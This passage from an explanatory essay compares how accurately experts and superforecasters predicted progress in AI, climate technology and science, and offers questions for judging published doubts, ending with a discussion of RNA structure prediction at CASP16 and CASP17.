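
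The specialists and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were less wrong. Across the four results, they gave the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the superforecasters. Better language models probably explain much of the progress on all four results, so the results are not independent.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

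Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both subjects. This made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The results do not support a general rule that experts are too pessimistic about progress in their own field.

Across the 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group did better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which favours such rules. Extending the trend would also have worked fairly well for proteins. Mohammed AlQuraishi gave reasons to doubt that the CASP trend would continue, but his projection of it was closer to what happened. Extending the trend would have worked badly for weather, where scores had barely improved just before the breakthrough.

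The institute has since set up a standing panel to forecast AI progress. In late 2025, it asked the panel how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so the large gap between 14 and 33 percent was the difference between solving about two problems and solving five.

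A survey in April and May 2026 had a similar result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. Most of the increase they expected had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left, though the forecasts could still turn out to be right.

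By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on every question. Their median date for a model that could manage eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Specialists were closer to the truth about AI in the 2022 forecasts, but that may therefore not hold for newer ones.

### Forecasts by scientists and by AI experts

These surveys are good evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores. They are much weaker evidence about experts' doubts, like Palmer's, about how well machine learning would do in their own fields. A higher score on a mathematics test does not show that AI can beat a method that specialists have improved for decades.

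The panel's survey on AI in science did not fill this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists its 277 experts as 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy institutes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians who work on those problems might have answered differently, because they know more about why earlier attempts failed.

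Scientists and AI researchers tend to know different things. Weather scientists knew how good their physics-based models were but misjudged how far neural networks could improve. Some of the people who built neural networks for fluid equations understood the networks but misjudged the standard programs they compared them with. McGreivy and Hakim think weak comparisons were common partly because machine learning researchers lacked expertise in the subject, and an expert can make a standard program surprisingly fast. Hinton likewise knew a great deal about neural networks but made a forecast about a profession other than his own.

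It would be natural to trust people who know both sides. But Dueben, Rasp and Thuerey all did, and they still thought success unlikely.

Asking more people may help more than finding the ideal expert. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Readers can't tell from a single published doubt how much other specialists disagree with it. Several doubts from close colleagues, like those about weather models, are not much more informative.

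### Questions to ask about a published doubt

The invented example treated all doubts alike, but real skeptics give reasons, some much better than others. Five questions can help distinguish the stronger reasons from the weaker ones.

1. **What exactly does the author claim, and by when?** Replacing a whole forecasting system is harder than replacing one part of it. A doubt without a date may describe the next two years or all of the future.
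2. **Which resource does the author think will run short?** It might be data, computing power or new ideas. A shortage matters only if it stops the new method before it overtakes the best existing one.
3. **Does the limit apply to every method?** Palmer's estimate of $10^{30}$ years did not.
4. **How large was the best attempt so far?** A failure by a large, well-funded team is stronger evidence than the failure of a small prototype.
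5. **What result would change the author's mind?** If the author doesn't name one, an independent test may suggest a reasonable standard.

The last question is easiest to answer in a field with something like CASP. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funders pay scientists to set up more challenges like it. They suggest choosing problems that standard methods can't solve, or can solve only with great effort, and whose solutions scientists can check and agree are valuable. Machine learning teams would then have less opportunity to compare their models with weak methods or report only their successes.

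### A current doubt about RNA

In the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), published before the CASP17 results, CASP's organisers reject claims that deep learning has solved RNA and DNA structure. They write that deep learning methods are "usually no better than classical approaches" and that both approaches "fail badly" without similar known structures. Two of the five organisers, Andriy Kryshtafovych and Torsten Schwede, co-wrote the 2019 paper that called protein models "a long way" from X-ray accuracy. Later progress overtook that doubt about proteins, but this is not much reason to dismiss the current doubt about RNA and DNA.

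The organisers' claim is about how well existing methods work. They give no date and do not predict that deep learning will keep failing, and they add that new methods are appearing quickly, so a breakthrough in 2028 would not prove them wrong. A reader who concludes that RNA structure prediction will remain unsolved for years is making a separate forecast.

Known RNA structures are in short supply, especially ones similar to the target. Related sequences are also harder to collect for RNA than for proteins. Researchers have tried to get around both shortages. Kretsch and colleagues mention faster experiments, large amounts of low-resolution data and training a network on its own predictions, a method that also helped AlphaFold 2. It may help less with RNA, because a network that gets new folds wrong will produce many wrong training examples.

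Another team trained a model called structRFM on about 21 million RNA sequences, each with a computed pattern of paired nucleotides. Zhou (2026) reports in Xinhua's *中国科研团队发布开源核糖核酸序列基础模型* that adding what the model had learned to a program for predicting three-dimensional structures improved the predictions. The news report does not say whether structRFM can predict new folds in a blind test.

The shortage of similar structures limits programs that copy from templates, but it may not limit every method. In CASP16, predictors did well on one RNA without a template, and Kretsch and colleagues took this as a sign that related sequences contain usable information about structure. RNAbpFlow, another program, needs neither templates nor related sequences. It starts with random noise and builds a structure using the target's sequence and paired nucleotides. It got the overall shape right for 12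 of 14 RNA targets, compared with 8 for DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, according to Technology Networks' *New AI Tool Rivals AlphaFold 3 in Mapping RNA*. However, 14 targets is a small test, and RNAbpFlow's results depend partly on how accurately researchers know the pairs.

The doubt about RNA is better supported than the 2020 doubts about weather models because it rests on much larger attempts. AlphaFold 3, which handles RNA and DNA as well as proteins, was already available to CASP16 entrants. In a talk on RNA-Puzzles, another series of blind tests, Miao (2026) concluded that AlphaFold 3 was "not much better" than other programs. After CASP16, a public contest on the data science site Kaggle drew more than 1,700 teams, and the leading strategy searched for templates without using deep learning. Still, AlphaFold 3 is a general system, and a similar effort devoted to RNA alone might do better.

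The organisers do not say what would change their minds, but CASP16 suggests a standard. An automated deep learning program would have to score above 0.8 on several natural RNAs whose structures resemble nothing already known, and clearly outperform classical methods on the same targets. It would need several successes because a program may do well on a single target by luck. Miao also warns that recent programs may have been trained on a test structure or a close relative of it.

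CASP17 was a good opportunity to meet this standard. It released 35 RNA targets, and 103 groups submitted RNA models, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026). The conference took place in Rome in late November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that one Chinese team's program ranked first among automated entries for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. But a ranking only compares the entrants with one another, and some program would have come first even if all of them had done badly. A better measure is the number of previously unseen natural RNAs that scored above 0.8 in the full assessment, which was zero in 2024.
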